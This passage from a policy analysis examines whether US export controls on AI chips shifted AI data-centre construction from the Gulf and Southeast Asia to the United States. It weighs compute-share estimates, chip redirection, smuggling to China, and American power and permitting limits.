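The supercomputer figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), whose database covered only 10 to 20% of the world total. China discloses little about its clusters, and Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's cluster data, treat the Chinese numbers as a lower bound. The 72% comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and the 78% from SunMedia's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research. All of these figures measure where the chips are, but many of the customers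 use them over a network from elsewhere.

The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that the United States accounted for 45% of the electricity used by data centres of all kinds in 2024. AI computing is therefore much more concentrated in the United States than data centres in general.

Countries other than the United States and China together have about 18% of the world's AI computing power. The Gulf and Southeast Asia share this with Europe, Japan, India and others. DayOne's campus at Nusajaya in Johor, the largest well-documented one in the Gulf or Southeast Asia, has perhaps 1 to 1.5% of the world total. The first 200 MW of data centre capacity in Abu Dhabi will add about 0.5% once it is full of chips.

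### Whether the American share followed the controls

The American share seems to have risen sharply in 2026. You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, chips from the first half of 2026 make up about 37% of all the computing power added since 2022, assuming that the 72% figure runs to the middle of 2026. The American share before then would have been:

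(72% − 0.37 × 78%) ÷ 0.63 ≈ 68%

The rise from 68% to 78% is large, but its timing means the controls are not the obvious cause. In the first half of 2026, US policy towards the Gulf and Southeast Asia was stricter on paper than in practice. G42, Humain and Microsoft had licences for the Gulf, and Malaysian companies could still import chips without one. BIS had also begun to consider sales of H200s to China.

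Earlier restrictions could still have been reducing the Gulf's share, because G42's first chips under its November 2025 licence arrived only in May 2026. The war with Iran may also have reduced it. The two biggest recent changes, the UAE's exemption in July and the new licence requirements in November, came too late to affect these figures.

The controls on China raise the American share of AI computing power in another way. Outside China, the United States has about 80% of that power (72 ÷ 90). If China had bought 20% of the world's total instead of 10%, and other countries had split the rest in their current proportions, the American share would have been 64% rather than 72%. Controls on China could therefore have added several points to the American share even if no data centres moved from the Gulf or Southeast Asia to the United States.

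Allied countries are a useful comparison because most of their companies can import AI chips without a licence. TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest*, citing figures from the research firm Synergy, reports that Tokyo and Sydney dropped out of the 20 largest hyperscale data-centre markets in the past year. Indiana and Tennessee joined the list, as did Guangdong, even though China faces much stricter controls. The ranking includes ordinary cloud computing, so it is only a rough test of how the controls affect AI data centres. But something other than export controls must have helped Indiana overtake Tokyo.

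### The reasons companies gave

No developer whose project stalled in the Gulf or Johor is known to have said that it built in the United States instead because of export rules. Humain's American sites are the closest example of such a move, but Saudi Arabia's promise to invest in the United States could also explain them.

Companies that complained about the controls, as Microsoft and Oracle did in 2025, talked about losing business. Lenders in Southeast Asia now ask for licences or safer tenants. Both responses concern who will rent or finance a foreign site, and neither requires anyone to build in the United States instead.

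Executives and investors talk much more about electricity. A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that "power rules everything right now" and that chips with a power supply would have customers whatever the electricity cost.

This silence about export rules is only weak evidence. Companies rarely explain why they rejected a site, and a chipmaker or cloud company that needs licences has good reason not to criticise the officials who grant them. A hyperscaler could also have left Saudi Arabia off its list of possible sites years ago without announcing a project there.

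### How large the restricted projects are

The restricted projects are small compared with American construction so far. This table shows how long the United States would take to build the same capacity at 11 to 15 GW a year.

| Restricted capacity | Power | Equivalent American construction |
|---|---|---|
| Chips licensed for G42 and Humain in November 2025 | About 200 MW | 5 to 7 days |
| Khazna's first two AI sites in the UAE | 300 MW | 7 to 10 days |
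| Estimated capacity linked to China in Johor | About 500 MW | 12 to 17 days |
| Stargate UAE when finished | 1 GW | 3 to 5 weeks |
| The whole Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW | 4 to 5½ months |
| Humain's target for 2034 | 6 GW | 5 to 6½ months |

Even if every chip licensed for G42 and Humain had gone to the United States, the American share of world capacity would have risen by only about half a percentage point, too little to detect in Epoch AI's figures. The controls may therefore have moved some construction to the United States even though no effect is visible, but they can't explain much of the American boom.

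Middle Eastern data-centre plans for the 2030s are substantial. In May 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast more than 6 GW of capacity in the region by 2030. AI data centres worldwide will probably need more than 100 GW by then, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, so the Middle East could have up to about 6% of the total. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts 8.5 GW in large announced projects in the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

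Such forecasts have been too optimistic about the near term. SemiAnalysis also expected G42 alone to order hundreds of thousands of chips for 2026, but the company had received only a first batch by July.

One very large campus could still matter for training the most advanced models, even if the Gulf's total share stayed small. An unnamed US official suggested in 2025 that the most powerful training site in 2029 might be in the UAE, according to Just Security. That now looks less likely, both because the record for the largest site will pass 5 GW in the second half of 2028 if it keeps doubling every ten months, and because of the reported plan to spread out the Abu Dhabi campus.

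### Who got the refused chips

The best evidence on what happens to chips a country doesn't receive comes from China. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) examines Nvidia's plans to sell H200s there. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March 2026, when it reportedly stopped production and switched the capacity to its next-generation Vera Rubin chips, which American customers wanted.

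In that case, a lost foreign sale did free capacity for American buyers, but the sale was lost because Nvidia was waiting for Beijing to approve imports. Later that month, Nvidia announced that it would start making H200s for China again.

IFP argues that the trade-off is steep when memory is scarce. The H200 and the B200 use the same type of memory stack, and making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s. A B200 has more than twice the computing power of an H200, so American customers would lose about 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained:

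(75,000 × 36,000) ÷ (100,000 × 15,800) ≈ 1.7

Blocking exports of the H200s Nvidia already had in stock would not have put many of them in American data centres unless Nvidia had cut the price. It had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, but customers outside China had mostly moved on to Blackwell chips. It sold only 23,000 H100s and H200s in the last quarter of that year.

Buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia mostly want Blackwells and newer chips, as do American buyers. IFP cites a backlog of 3.6 million Blackwells in late 2025. The 70,000 chips licensed for G42 and Humain equal about 2% of that backlog, so refusing the licences would have let other buyers get their chips slightly sooner. The refused chips would probably have gone to an American company, since Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of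 2025, up from 63% early in 2024.

An American buyer doesn't necessarily mean an American site, since Microsoft can install the same chip in Johor without a licence.

Some restricted chips also reached China, where they added nothing to American capacity. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's computing power. Trade records suggest some went through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

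### Other reasons to build in the United States

American companies would have built mainly at home even without the controls. According to Synergy, 62% of the world's hyperscale operators have their headquarters in the United States, and the country accounts for almost half of revenue in several large parts of the cloud market. Building near a company's existing engineers, suppliers and lenders is also easier.

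The largest companies have been able to pay for much of the construction from their profits, but in June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at the five largest would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow more, sell shares or spend their savings, which would make outside money more valuable. Gulf funds could provide some of that money, but in an August study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the most advanced AI computing.

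Tax breaks help too, though less than their size suggests. Federal law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment from their taxable profits in the first year, and Congress made this permanent in 2025. In the Carnegie model, losing that benefit would cost a 100 MW site only $61 million of its $10 billion value, because the owner could still deduct the same cost over several years. State tax breaks are worth more than five times as much. India's twenty-year tax holiday could save a similar site more than $500 million, but India still ranks below the United States because construction takes longer there.

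**Federal permits and land.** In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews and other federal permits for data centres that need more than 100 MW of new power, and to offer federal land. His order replaced one that President Biden had signed that January, which also offered federal sites for AI data centres. The Energy Department then chose four sites in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

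These measures help most when a project needs federal land or a federal permit for a new power line or pipeline. Most data centres are on private land and depend on local permits and state-regulated utilities. None of the five largest AI data centres in Epoch AI's list is at any of the four Energy Department sites.

Fast construction on private land has mattered more so far. The developers of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had the first 147 MW running in 13 months, partly by using on-site gas turbines. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi was still being commissioned 19 months after the campus was announced, although the war had disrupted the work.

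### What limits further American construction

If the United States keeps about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and the world needs 100 GW by 2030, American sites will need about 75 GW, or 43 GW more than the estimate for late 2026. The American grid has about 1,250 GW of generating capacity, but from 2000 to 2023 it added the equivalent of only about 50 GW of plants that run around the clock. The country would have to provide nearly that much in about four years for AI alone.

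Phillips-Robins and colleagues collected these waiting times in the first half of 2026, partly from the International Energy Agency:

| What a developer needs | Waiting time |
|---|---|
| Grid connection for a data centre, United States overall | 1 to 3 years |
| Grid connection in California | 3 years |
| Grid connection in Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years |
| Large transformer in North America | More than 2 years on average, up to 5 |
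| Large gas turbine | 2 to 3 years or more |
| Complete on-site power supply | 1 to 2 years |

The queue for new power plants is even longer. In 2024 the median large project waited 30 months for approval to connect to the grid and another 35 months to start operating. If those times still apply, a plant whose owner applies in December 2026 will open in about May 2032. The United States has also been slow to build transmission lines, averaging 700 new miles a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 miles a year in the previous five years.

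Companies avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site, which can let a data centre open a year or more sooner. The first Colossus site in Tennessee uses about 460 MW of gas turbines, and Meta plans 400 MW of on-site generation in Ohio. But GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, has sold all the turbines it can make through 2028. Smaller turbines are easier to get, but a site that needs several gigawatts would need many of them. On-site power also usually costs more than grid power and exposes local residents to pollution.

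Polls show that data centres are unpopular, partly because people blame them for higher electricity bills. By June 2026 legislators had proposed laws to block new data centres in several states, including Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, and some members of Congress wanted a national moratorium. Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubted that the broadest proposals would pass.

If one state imposed a moratorium, developers would probably move projects to another state before moving them abroad. They already choose places with favourable rules and available power, often far from large cities. American construction would be at greater risk if many states tightened their rules at once, or if the states with favourable rules ran out of power.

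### What happens when power is scarcer than chips

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in an interview quoted by Phillips-Robins and colleagues that "the biggest issue we are now having is not a compute glut" but power. How much a chip refused for export adds to American capacity depends on whether chips or power are in short supply.

| What American data centres lack | What a chip refused to Riyadh can do |
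|---|---|
| Chips, but not power | Start work at an American site that would have stood partly empty |
| Power, but not chips | Wait for electricity, or go to a third country |
| Both | Replace an older chip that does less work for the same power |

Replacing older chips would give the United States more computing power without new construction. In late 2026, different companies are probably in each of the three situations.

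In the Carnegie model's pre-war ranking, the United States came just behind the UAE, so a hyperscaler that could not get a licence for Abu Dhabi had good reason to choose Texas. But if a power shortage made the American site take a year longer than usual, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. The company would then do better in Finland or Canada, where it could normally import the chips without a licence.

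A state-backed company would more likely wait, as G42 did in 2025.

### Whether Gulf sites replace American ones

Critics believe the Gulf deals move data centres abroad that companies could have built in the United States. When the deals were announced in May 2025, opponents accused the administration of selling the century's most important infrastructure to the highest bidder. According to Powers, the Gulf has financed American technology for two decades and now also wants to host some of the infrastructure.

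Chips are limited, as the critics say. Filling the whole Abu Dhabi campus would take almost half as many Blackwell chips as Nvidia had in its order backlog in late 2025. But G42 and its partners would spread the purchases over many years, and Nvidia's production should grow in the meantime.

Just Security warns that American companies may put less pressure on Washington to fix slow permits and power shortages at home if they can build in the Gulf. The administration could reduce that risk by requiring cloud companies to keep a large share of their chips in the United States, or by linking further Gulf approvals to equal domestic progress.

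So far, the Gulf deals don't seem to have weakened the pressure for permitting reform much. Trump signed his permitting order two months after announcing the deals, and American companies have kept spending heavily at home. These companies have a strong reason to keep asking for reform, because even short delays are expensive. The objection would become more serious if the Gulf could take a large share of their new projects.

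Supporters of foreign sites answer that the United States can't power everything its companies want to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend spreading data centres across allied countries, with the Gulf playing a limited part. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to give AI projects priority, while an American developer may have to deal with several utilities, regulators and landowners. American sites would also serve some foreign customers poorly, because those customers need nearby computing for live services or have to keep their data in their own country.

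The Gulf can relieve only part of the American power shortage. A 5 GW campus running all year would use about 44 TWh of electricity, or roughly 5% of what the six Gulf states generated in 2023. A worldwide AI industry drawing 100 GW all year would need about 876 TWh, slightly more than those states' total generation that year. The region is also too far from East Asia for some live services, and the war has shown that its data centres are military targets.

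The supporters still have the better case for the sites built up to late 2026. The chips could have moved to the United States, but the buildings and electricity could not, and in many places American companies were already building as fast as the power supply allowed. For the next several gigawatts, the answer depends on whether American developers can connect new sites to power before the chips arrive. If they can, each large shipment to the Gulf will reduce the capacity that can be built in the United States.
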